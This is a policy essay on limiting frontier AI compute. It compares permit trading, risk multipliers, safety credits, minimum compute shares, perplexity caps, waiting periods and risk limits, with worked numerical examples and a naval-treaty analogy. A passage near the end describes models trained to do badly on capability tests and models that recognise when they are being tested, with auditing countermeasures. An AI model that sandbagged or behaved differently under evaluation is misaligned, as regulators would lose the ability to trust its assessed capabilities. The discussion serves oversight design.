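Suppose each unit of compute Ash uses does three times as much expected harm as each unit Elm uses. Before they trade, each uses 10 units, and the expected harm is 10 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 40. After Ash buys 5 units from Elm, it is 15 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 50. Expected harm has risen by a quarter, although total FLOP is unchanged.

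Christoph's multiplier could prevent this if the regulator set it correctly. Ash would need three permits for every unit and Elm one. When each had used ten units, Ash's next unit would be worth $60 million but require three permits, so Ash could pay up to $20 million per permit. Elm would also value a permit at $20 million, so neither would have reason to trade.

Other multipliers give other results. In each case below, the regulator issues just enough permits for both developers to use ten units, and the companies then trade freely:

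| Multiplier for Ash | Multiplier for Elm | Units Ash uses | Units Elm uses | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 43 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 | 59 |

A multiplier of 1.5 is half the correct value, but it still removes about two-thirds of the extra harm. So the regulator doesn't need to get the multiplier exactly right, as long as it can tell which developer is more dangerous.

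The last row is more worrying, and it may be the most realistic. Christoph would give lower multipliers to developers with better safeguards. A leading company can afford the best security staff and the most thorough evaluations, so Ash might well score 0.8 and Elm 1.2. If good safeguards make Ash's models safer than Elm's, it makes sense for Ash to train more. But if the danger comes from advancing the frontier, the multiplier rewards the wrong company and leads to a worse outcome than unweighted trade. A multiplier would have to reflect the model's capability as well as its developer's safeguards, which raises the prediction problem that Scher and colleagues described.

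The improvement gained per FLOP also varies within a single company. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that training a model to reason step by step probably improves it more per FLOP than further pre-training. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a counterpart with extra reasoning training. With a small amount of additional compute, o1 scored 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Part of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when it answered, so the comparison overstates the effect of training alone. It still suggests that a regulator would need different multipliers for different kinds of training and would have to revise them as methods changed.

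A single multiplier for each developer would not discourage large runs either, since one large run would need no more permits than several small ones with the same total compute. The regulator could charge more per FLOP as runs get larger, but a per-run cap would be simpler and would hold no matter how much a company was willing to pay.

The regulator can adjust for differences over time more easily, by using the carry-over rate. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency mentioned earlier, a carry-over rate of one-third would shrink a balance of 9 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^26 over two years. The developer could then achieve as much with the smaller balance as it could have with the original when it saved it.

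## The case for exchanging safety work or other uses for allowance

Conversion changes what compute is used for, whereas selling allowance changes who uses it and saving allowance changes when. A regulator might give each developer separate allowances for frontier training, safety research and external inference, and let it exchange some of one for more of another. Or it might grant safety credits, which are extra training FLOP in return for approved safety research, as described earlier. One-for-one exchanges between uses leave total compute unchanged, but safety credits raise it.

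The case for letting companies exchange one use of compute for another is that a regulator can't foresee which mix of work suits each company, and the argument for safety credits is that companies have too little reason to do safety research. Both arguments depend on the exchange rate and on whether an inspector can tell one use from another.

### Cruisers and destroyers

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 (formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) allowed limited exchanges between uses. It set separate limits on the total tonnage of large-gun cruisers, small-gun cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. A country could move tonnage between small-gun cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 percent of the limit for the category that received it. The United States had a limit of 150,000 tons for destroyers,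 so it could add up to 15,000 tons of them by building fewer small-gun cruisers.

The rule was a compromise. France had wanted each country to declare an overall total and move perhaps 10 percent between categories after giving notice, according to *Naval Limitation*, a newspaper report from the conference. Britain preferred a limit for each category. Another report, *Naval Armaments*, called a ton of submarine and a ton of cruiser "obviously not interchangeable units". But Britain accepted some transfers. TIME reported in February 1930 that the British government wanted to allow them from large to small cruisers to reflect "the special needs of countries which require a large proportion of small cruisers". Britain also proposed complete freedom to exchange small cruisers for destroyers, but the final treaty allowed only 10 percent to be transferred between those two categories.

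The right to transfer a percentage of its fleet is of little use to a country with few ships. *Naval Armaments* reported that Italy's delegation voiced the smaller powers' concern that a country with three 10,000-ton cruisers would gain nothing from being allowed to transfer a tenth of them. A small AI developer could have the same complaint if a tenth of its allowance were too little for a useful training run.

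A separate clause set an exchange rate for large cruisers. The United States could build eighteen of them, averaging 10,000 tons, but could replace each of the last three with 15,166 tons of small cruisers. The odd figure seems to come from bargaining over totals. Replacing all three would bring the American cruiser limit to 338,998 tons, two tons below Britain's.

American admirals still disagreed about whether this made the fleets equal. In the U.S. Senate's summary of their testimony, *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930), Admiral Pratt calls the option "absolute equality of tonnage". Rear Admiral Day objected that the United States could match Britain ton for ton only with ships it did not need. An exchange rate between kinds of compute could cause the same disagreement, since equal FLOP need not mean equal capability.

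The treaty also let a country put off replacing an old ship without losing the right to replace it later, although its fleet still had to meet the tonnage limits at the end of 1936. In general, a country could not start a replacement more than three years before the old ship reached its age limit.

The naval treaty defined ship types by displacement and gun size, and countries had to report both soon after they began building a ship. Compute inspectors would have no such measurement to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable.

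### Minimum shares for customers and safety

AI Futures Project's August proposal avoids exchange rates by setting minimum shares of compute. Its example minimums are 70 percent for external inference and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities research, including training. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

Suppose a developer's chips do 10^28 FLOP a year. At least 7 × 10^27 must go to customers and at least 2.5 × 10^27 to safety research, so capabilities research gets at most 5 × 10^26. The developer may move compute from capabilities to the other uses, but it can't go below either minimum to train a larger model.

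These shares reset each period, so a developer cannot bank what it doesn't use. A developer that does no capabilities research this year may still use only 5 percent of its compute for it next year. If a regulator let it carry the unused share forward, it could use 10 percent next year, but then it would have to break one of the minimums. The shares also don't limit capabilities research to a fixed amount of compute, so a developer that doubles its chips doubles the FLOP it may use for that research.

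The length of the averaging period still matters. If the regulator checks only the yearly average, a developer could put all its chips into capabilities research for 18 days and do none for the rest of the year. It would use no more FLOP than a developer that spread the work evenly, but it could finish a large run much sooner.

A developer that can't save its compute allowance can still use the compute and save the results. AI Futures Project warns that if the government paused training by requiring companies to use all their compute for customers, the companies might generate training data in advance and use it later. An outside company could also buy inference as a customer, use it to make training data and send the data back to the developer. The proposal would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers' use.

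### Publishing safety research

A regulator enforcing a safety minimum directly would have to decide which research counts as safety work. AI Futures Project expects this to be very difficult, because companies know more about their work than regulators do and most research probably advances both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents and make the model more useful to customers.

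The proposed solution is to make companies publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. It might spend $100 million on an algorithm that puts it six months ahead, but not on one that its rivals get the same day. The inspector only has to check that the company published the research, which is far easier than judging its purpose.

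Publication has a cost for safety too. If researchers have to publish all their code, a company may keep its best systems out of their experiments, and the results may then say little about those systems. AI Futures Project suggests a compromise:

- The minimum starts at about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spend it all on capabilities.
- Companies publish all results, and all code apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design.
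- Researchers can ask auditors for further exceptions, but the auditors see everything and make sure that any capabilities progress becomes public.
- The minimum rises, perhaps to 25 percent, once the rules produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress.

This would probably discourage companies from hiding capabilities projects under a safety label. It would not stop honest safety research from making models more capable, and publication would spread those improvements to every developer. To model its proposal, AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent of compute for safety advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent directly on them. If that is right, the effective share for capabilities would double from 5 percent to 10.

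### A larger cap for an approved safety case

Calero's scheme would reward companies for safety research with a larger yearly cap, whereas minimum shares force them to do it. To earn the increase, a company would need an approved safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that it can manage the faster progress the extra compute would bring. Christoph's risk multiplier has a similar purpose but does not change the cap.

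Calero argues that the larger cap would give companies a reason to invest more in safety than their commercial interests justify. A company pays for its safety research, but much of the benefit goes to competitors and the public. It therefore gains much more commercially from making a chatbot more reliable than from reducing the risk of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

Ash and Elm, the two developers from the trading example, show how the reward might work. Each again has ten units. Suppose a safety case costs $100 million to prepare and leads to improvements in a company's own products worth $80 million. Neither company would prepare one for commercial reasons alone. If approval brings an extra half unit of allowance, that half unit is worth almost $30 million to Ash, so Ash would come out about $10 million ahead. Elm has less use for the allowance and would gain less than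 $10 million from it, so it still wouldn't prepare the case.

The reward is therefore strongest for the company that most wants to train, which may be the company whose safety matters most. The reward disappears if the cap is too loose for any company to reach.

Granting a larger allowance for a safety case also rewards the result, so a company that makes its case with a few small, clever experiments gets the same increase as one that uses a huge amount of compute. But someone has to decide whether the case is good enough. Calero notes that experts disagree about the main danger, from an AI takeover to concentration of power, and about what would protect people from it. He suggests that a general slowdown might be better than a dispute over what counts as safe enough. His larger cap would bring back some of that dispute, but with less at stake, because an unconvinced regulator can refuse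 the increase and keep the original cap.

In its own proposal to limit risk directly, AI Futures Project raises further problems with safety cases. Companies would press assessors to call their systems safe, and a government could use the assessors' judgment to punish a company it disliked. Assessments of near-term risk might do little to encourage research whose benefits come years later.

A safety case covers particular systems and safeguards, but a company that banked its extra allowance for two years might use it on a far more capable model. The regulator could let the extra allowance expire, even if ordinary allowance carries over in full, or ask for a new safety case before the company uses it.

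### The exchange rate

A simpler scheme would pay for safety research by quantity. Suppose, as an illustration, that safety research does not draw on a developer's account and each FLOP of it earns k FLOP of training allowance. With an ordinary allowance of A and safety research of S, the developer gets

training allowance = A + kS

A developer with ten units of allowance that does four units of safety research has a total of 12 units if k is 0.5, 14 if k is 1 and 18 if k is 2. The industry's total grows in the same way, so the regulator can no longer set it in advance, because it depends on how much safety research companies choose to do.

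A higher rate doesn't always produce more safety research. Suppose the developer has enough chips for 50 units of research a year and wants to do as much training as it can. If C is the 50 units, the most it can train is (A + kC) / (1 + k), and it uses the rest of its chips for the safety research that earns the allowance:

| Rate, k | Safety research (units) | Training (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.4 | 13.6 |
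| 0.5 | 26.7 | 23.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 36.7 |

At a rate of 2, the developer needs only half a unit of safety research for each extra unit of training, so it does less safety research than at lower rates. But if the rate is very low, such as 0.1, few companies would do the ten units of safety research needed to gain one unit of training.

Mislabelled work raises the total further. In the earlier example, the developer reports four units of safety research at a rate of 0.5, and does 12 units of training if all four are genuine. If one of the four is really capabilities research, it does 13 units of capabilities work and three of safety. If all four are, it does 16 units of capabilities work, 60 percent more than its original allowance, and no safety research. Each mislabelled FLOP isn't charged against the allowance and also earns the developer another half a FLOP.

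Publication would be less effective when safety work earns allowance than under AI Futures Project's minimum shares. A company might publish a capabilities result, even though rivals will see it, if doing so earns training allowance. It could also run thousands of nearly identical experiments and publish them all. Competitors would learn nothing useful from them and safety researchers very little, but the company would earn full credit.

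The regulator could limit the damage from mislabelling by deducting safety research from the developer's account and then refunding part of it. At a refund rate of 0.5, a developer that mislabelled everything could use its allowance of ten units, get five back, use those, get 2.5 back, and so on. Its total would approach 20 units, twice its allowance. For an allowance A and a refund rate k below 1, the limit is A / (1 − k). If safety research is exempt from the allowance, only the number of chips the developer has limits how much capabilities work it can do under that label.

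With the refund, an honest developer that used four units for safety research would have eight left for training, compared with 12 under the original rule. Each FLOP of safety research would still reduce the developer's training, though by less than a FLOP of other research would. A cap on all R&D compute, like Calero's, would have this effect if it counted safety experiments and then refunded part of the compute they used.

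### Limits, baselines and reviews

A limit on conversions, like the 10 percent in the naval treaty, would keep the credits from growing indefinitely. In the same example, the developer could earn at most one unit of credit, after two units of safety research. But if it mislabelled all four units, it would still do 15 units of capabilities work, only one fewer than without the limit, because the mislabelled work would not be charged to the account. The limit works much better if the regulator also charges safety research to the account. The developer could then do no more than 11 units of capabilities work, even if it mislabelled some of it.

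The drawback is that a developer has no reason to do more safety research for credit once it reaches the limit.

A baseline addresses the risk that the regulator will reward research a company would have done anyway. If a developer receives two units of training allowance for four units of safety research, but had already planned three of those four, the regulator is giving two units of allowance for one extra unit of research. With a baseline of three units, only the fourth would count, and the developer would earn half a unit of allowance.

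Baselines are hard to set fairly. If the regulator based them on each company's past safety research, companies that had done the most would find it hardest to earn credit, and others could cut back before the scheme began to lower their baselines. A regulator could avoid this by setting a common minimum and giving credit only for work above it. AI Futures Project wants to pilot a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent of compute. A common minimum would not solve the labelling problem, because a company could meet it with genuine research and then earn credit by labelling other work as safety research.

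Reviewing research after it is finished could catch both mislabelled work and useless experiments. As an alternative to publication, AI Futures Project suggests that auditors check whether research is really about safety and estimate how much it would improve the company's frontier models. AI Futures Project would use those estimates to adjust the minimum share, but a regulator could also subtract them from a credit. If four units of research earned two units of allowance and improved capabilities as much as 0.8 units of training would, the developer would receive 1.2 units. If the capabilities gain were larger than the credit, the developer would receive nothing.

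Reviews take time, so a developer might do the research this year and receive the allowance next year. This delay forces the developer to save, even under a scheme with no banking. If efficiency triples each year, as mentioned earlier, the regulator would have to cut a two-unit credit to two-thirds of a unit to cancel the benefit of waiting.

Reviewers would also face the problems that led AI Futures Project to prefer publication, since companies would know more than the reviewers and most research would have mixed effects. A limit on credits is cruder than review, but it still applies when reviewers are wrong. A regulator could start with a low limit and raise it only if reviews showed that the credits were leading to useful safety research.

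## The case for limiting something other than compute

Expiring allowances, permit markets and safety credits all depend on counting FLOP, which are only a proxy for what models can do. Critics of compute limits would rather restrict whatever causes the harm, or something closer to it than FLOP are. When the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed rules for pacing AI in November 2026, neither company chose FLOP as its unit.

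### How fast a fixed allowance loosens

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from each FLOP. Researchers usually estimate its growth by how much less compute developers need to reach the same result a year later. Estimates range from about threefold to perhaps sixtyfold a year, mostly because researchers define "the same result" differently.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard passages of text, and found that the FLOP needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. Their 95 percent range was five to fourteen months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold.

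Later work by Epoch AI suggests a gain of about sixfold. It uses scores on many tests of ability instead of text prediction, so it also captures improvements that developers make after pre-training. But the estimate depends partly on outsiders' guesses, because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute.

Catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a leading model's existing capability falls, is faster still. A follower can copy published methods or train on the leading model's answers. In a rough analysis in late 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI suggested that catch-up could be as fast as sixtyfold a year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10^27 FLOP would take less than 2 × 10^25 a year later. This is the least certain of the three figures because it depends on a few unusually efficient models, some of which may do better on tests than in ordinary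 use.

The first two figures matter more for a leading company's own allowance. At the sixfold rate, an allowance of 10^27 FLOP would achieve as much after two years as 36 × 10^27 FLOP does today, which is four times what it would achieve at the threefold rate.

A developer can also improve a model it has already trained. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of pre-training compute. The 1 percent figure predates the heavy use of reasoning training, so the share is probably higher now. Developers under a FLOP limit could still use these methods to gain capability with relatively little compute.

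### A limit on how well models predict text

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so tracking that skill is the key to understanding progress.

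A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If a test passage has N tokens and the model gave probabilities p1 to pN to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN)

A lower score is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of one-half every time would score 0.69.

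According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it might start.

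The main reason to prefer this kind of limit to a compute limit is that it does not loosen as algorithms improve. A better algorithm brings a developer closer to the limit, just as more chips would. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who made the same point in a personal capacity.

But perplexity doesn't reflect much of what developers do after pre-training. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would barely have slowed that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity.

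Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look better per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 1,000 before dividing by the number of tokens. If one company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 0.67. Only the second company would have crossed a limit of 0.7.

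Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve that problem. The companies would still need a common test that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's published curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that the test data are limited.

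On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how much smarter than humans AI may become, with the limit rising as safety methods improve. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes a system of tiers. To move up, a company would have to show that it had protected itself against the next tier's risks, starting with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI would measure intelligence by perplexity, but it did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

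### Amodei's waiting period

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on the same day as the OpenAI statement, Amodei (2026) turned this aim into five principles for legislation, the last two of which would directly limit progress.

One alternative to limiting compute is Amodei's proposed speed limit. After training a substantially more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, with narrow exceptions for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the limit to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

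The other principle concerns the frontier as a whole. UA.News reports that Amodei names two possible rules: a limit on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, or a ban on training and deploying models above a certain capability without matching safety measures. He prefers the second, so neither of the limits he favours is stated in compute. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that he gives no values for them.

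Compute could still decide which companies the law covers. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports a claim by David Sacks, a presidential adviser on science and technology, that Anthropic is lobbying for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Sacks says this would burden many smaller companies. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that a leaked Anthropic draft would let the government block models based on potential harm rather than compute. A model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

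The waiting period has an advantage over a compute allowance if AI takes over AI research, because only the waiting period sets a minimum time between generations of models. Suppose each new model helps build the next. With a 90-day wait, there can be at most about four generations a year, however fast the models work and however efficient their algorithms are. With Anthropic's 14 days, there could be 26.

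The rule does not limit the size of each step, though, and a company might try to avoid the wait by presenting one large improvement as several small ones. Companies also cannot bank extra waiting time, so one that waits six months longer than required cannot take six months off its next wait.

AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version that would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after they finish training it. It expects this to slow progress less than its minimum compute shares at first, but more once AI is highly capable, because research then depends more on the newest models. The public might also get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, which raises the same labelling problem as safety credits.

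### Limits on research and risk

The Institute for Progress proposes that the government identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff to serving customers, developing new applications or making further automation safer. Other AI research could continue, and overall progress might still be much faster than today.

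People who disagree about the future could accept such a rule, because those who doubt that automation will greatly accelerate AI expect the threshold never to matter, and those who fear it will get a plan in advance. But IFP leaves open which research the limits should cover, for example whether to choose it by its speed or by the capabilities it aims at. Agreement may be harder once there are specific thresholds to debate.

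AI Futures Project would prefer that the government limit risk directly, rather than compute, if it could do so well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk of a company's plans for a coming period, and the regulator would average their estimates. Its example limit is 1 percent existential risk per month for each company. Three companies at that limit would create a total risk of about 40 percent over 17 months. This is appallingly high, but it is lower than the 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover that the example gives for AI development at full speed.

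A risk limit rewards choices that a compute limit penalises. Suppose a safer algorithm needs ten times as many FLOP. A developer that adopts it can do only a tenth as much training under a compute allowance, but gets credit for the lower risk under a risk limit. A risk limit would also let a company that catches a model misbehaving withdraw that model and fix the problem without slowing all its other work.

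Risk may also be better suited to banking than FLOP are, because a percentage point of risk means roughly the same thing whenever a company incurs it, while a FLOP becomes more powerful over time. If a company incurs a 0.5 percent risk each month for six months and 4 percent in the seventh, its total is about 7 percent, the same as if it had incurred 1 percent every month.

Existential risk is hard to measure because nobody can check an estimate against a long record of past disasters, and assessors would face the pressures described earlier. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Two honest inspectors should get the same number for a bank balance in FLOP, though it may be a poor measure of danger.

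### Taxes and quantity limits

A regulator could also set a price on compute instead of a limit, as in the tax that Calero combines with a yearly cap. Martin Weitzman showed in his 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities* when each works better. The regulator does not know exactly how much the regulated activity is worth to companies. A limit fixes the amount of activity regardless of that value, while a tax lets companies do more when the value is high and less when it is low.

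Suppose the regulator expects that after Ash, from the trading example, has used q units, its next unit will be worth 100 − 4q million dollars, but the 100 could equally well turn out to be 80 or 120. The regulator can limit Ash to ten units or impose a tax of $60 million per unit, which would also lead Ash to use ten if the 100 were right. With the tax, Ash uses five units if the figure is 80 and fifteen if it is 120.

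The better policy depends on how quickly the harm from each extra unit rises. The table compares a gentle rise, in which the next unit does 50 + q million dollars of harm, with a steep one, in which it does 6q million. The loss is how much worse off society is than if the regulator had known Ash's true figures and made the best choice.

| | Best use, low and high case | Loss with the limit | Loss with the tax |
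|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle rise in harm | 6 and 14 units | $40 million | $2.5 million |
| Steep rise in harm | 8 and 12 units | $20 million | $45 million |

Weitzman's general result, for straight-line curves like these, is

average advantage of the tax = σ² × (v − h) / (2v²)

Here v is how steeply the company's benefit from each extra unit falls, h is how steeply the harm from each extra unit rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the benefit. In the example, v is 4, σ² is 400, and h is 1 or 6. A tax is better when v is larger than h, and a quantity limit is better when h is larger. If AI suddenly becomes dangerous above a certain level, h is very large near that level, so the result supports Calero's choice of a hard cap for that kind of harm.

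The formula assumes that surprises about benefit and harm are unrelated. In AI, they may well occur together, because a new algorithm can make each FLOP both more profitable and more dangerous. Suppose that in the gentle case, whenever the value of each unit to Ash rises by $20 million, the harm from it rises by the same amount. Ten units is then the best use in the high case too, but the tax still leads Ash to use fifteen, causing a loss of $62.5 million, while a limit causes none.

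Banking makes a compute limit a little more like a tax, because developers can shift their use to the years when compute is worth most to them. This is useful if harm rises gently with each year's use, but risky if it rises steeply. Weitzman's argument therefore gives some support to expiring allowances, but only if FLOP track harm closely enough for a FLOP limit to stay at the right level.

### What a regulator can measure before training

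The best argument for limiting compute rather than any of these alternatives is that a regulator can count it before a dangerous model exists. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate the FLOP for a run in advance, and that an outside party such as a cloud company can check the total without learning the developer's technical secrets. If a developer's account holds 10^27 FLOP and a planned run needs 2 × 10^27, the regulator can refuse the run before it starts.

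A capability limit usually gives less warning than a compute limit, as Scher and colleagues pointed out. A limit on perplexity is a partial exception, because a developer can measure perplexity throughout pre-training and stop at the limit. But the developer still cannot tell how much capability the model will gain from reasoning training later.

Companies could also make a model look less capable than it is to avoid stricter rules, for example by training it to do badly on tests of AI research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on those tasks, which should reveal hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's research records for signs of cheating. A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting this awareness to increase as perplexity falls, so capability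 tests may become less reliable when they matter most.

This is a strong argument for keeping a compute measure, but it does not show that compute should be the only limit. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter, to find models that need closer examination, and think regulators generally should not use it to determine which safeguards a developer needs. A compute allowance would rely on the measure more heavily than they recommend. A regulator could use the allowance to limit training in advance and a capability test to decide whether the developer may use the trained model.

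### Adjusting the allowance for efficiency

A regulator could also keep the allowance in step with better algorithms by stating it in effective compute. This is FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use them, relative to a base year. If E is the effective allowance and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years the developer gets

allowance in FLOP = E / g^t

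With E at 10^27 and g at 3, the allowance falls from 10^27 FLOP in the first year to about 3.3 × 10^26 in the second. The regulator has to adjust saved allowance as well. Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer saves its whole first-year allowance and the scheme has no other reduction for carry-over. In units of 10^26 FLOP, it would have the following in the second year:

| What the regulator adjusts | New allowance | Saved balance | Total FLOP | Total in first-year FLOP |
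|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| New allowance only | 3.3 | 10 | 13.3 | 40 |
| New allowance and balance | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 20 |

Only the last row gives the developer the two years of effective allowance that the regulator intended. In the middle row, saving lets the developer achieve twice that amount.

The result depends on g, and companies would have a lot to gain from disputing its value. If the regulator adjusts by three when the true rate is six, the developer in the last row can do twice as much as intended. If it adjusts by six when the true rate is three, the developer can do only half as much as intended. The error compounds, so by the third year a new allowance would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the threefold rate but 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the sixfold rate.

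The right index depends on the regulator's goal, so better data would not settle the whole dispute. A regulator that wants to slow the leading companies needs to know how fast efficiency grows at the frontier. If the goal is instead to stop anyone from reaching a fixed capability, the much higher catch-up rate may be more relevant, and even a small unadjusted allowance would soon be too large.

Companies also improve at different rates. A common index would cut Elm's allowance because Ash had found a better algorithm, even if Ash kept it secret. Separate indexes would avoid this, but each company would have to reveal its methods to the regulator, and its allowance would shrink as it improved them. The rule from Al Ramiah and colleagues relies on published results, lowering a limit after each efficiency record. If the regulator did the same, companies would have a reason to stop publishing.

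Better efficiency does not always call for a lower limit. Heim and Koessler note that a regulator might raise a threshold if it learned that models above the threshold posed little risk, or if society became better at handling attacks and failures. An index based only on efficiency would keep lowering the limit even in those cases. It could also fall behind if progress sped up, since it relies on past progress. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's warning that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

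A regulator could avoid annual disputes by announcing a schedule in advance, such as a threefold cut each year, and reviewing it every few years. The schedule would certainly be somewhat wrong, but a developer would know what its saved allowance would be worth next year. If the regulator could revise the index at any time, a developer that saved would also be betting on the regulator's next estimate.

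## Would developers save their allowance?

Better algorithms make a saved FLOP more useful every year, which could give a developer a reason to wait. The strength of that reason depends on what the developer would gain from extra compute next year and what it would lose to rivals in the meantime.

### A condition for saving

The simplest assumption is that the value of training is proportional to effective compute, so twice as much is worth twice as much. As in the previous section, let g be the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If a developer saves a FLOP, a share c of it survives to the next year and achieves g times as much per FLOP as it would have today. By waiting, the developer gives up a return r. This includes interest and anything else that a year's delay costs, such as customers who move to a competitor with a newer model. Saving pays when

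c × g > 1 + r

With g at 3, the carry-over rate makes a large difference:

| Carry-over rate, c | c × g | Saving pays if a year's wait costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 200 percent |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 50 percent |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 percent, so it never pays |

With full carry-over, few ordinary investments would return as much as an unused allowance. But a developer would face the same choice every year, so one that found waiting worthwhile once would never train anything. No AI company behaves like that, which suggests that the assumption behind this reasoning is incomplete.

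A second assumption is that value rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Each doubling then adds the same amount, so going from ten units to twenty is worth no more than going from one to two. Suppose a developer has the same allowance, A, in each of two years. It uses x in the first year and y = A + c(A − x) in the second. The total value to it is

ln x + ln(g × y) / (1 + r)

Since ln(g × y) equals ln g + ln y, better algorithms add the same amount to the second year's value however much the developer saves, so they don't affect the decision to save. If the developer uses A in both years, a FLOP moved from the first year to the second is worth c / (1 + r) times as much as before, which is less than one whenever waiting has a cost, even with full carry-over. The developer therefore spends its whole allowance each year and would borrow if it could. With a 20 percent cost of waiting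 and no charge for borrowing, it would use 1.09 allowances in the first year and 0.91 in the second.

In both models, a FLOP used next year provides three times as much effective compute as one used this year. They give different results because the logarithmic model also applies this gain to the rest of next year's allowance. The developer therefore already has three times as much effective compute that year, so each further unit is worth a third as much, which cancels the gain from saving a FLOP.

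Between these extremes, value might rise with effective compute to the power a, where a is between 0 and 1. Saving the first FLOP then pays when

c × g^a > 1 + r

Setting a to 1 gives the first model, and the condition approaches the logarithmic one as a gets close to 0. If a is one-half, g^a is about 1.73. With a 20 percent cost of waiting, the developer then saves about 35 percent of its first allowance under full carry-over and nothing at a carry-over rate of one-half.

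### Evidence on returns to scale

The technical evidence favours the logarithmic case. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an older interview, Patel asked Amodei why larger training runs produce better models. Amodei replied that nobody really knew, but suggested that each tenfold increase in scale captures more of the subtle patterns in the data. If so, developers have to multiply their compute to keep making similar gains.

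However, a developer sells useful work, and a small technical improvement might let a model finish a job it used to fail. Revenue has grown much faster than a logarithm would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold. If Anthropic's compute grew as fast as OpenAI's and its algorithms became three times as efficient, its effective compute rose twelvefold. Tenfold revenue from twelvefold effective compute would imply that a is about 0.9.

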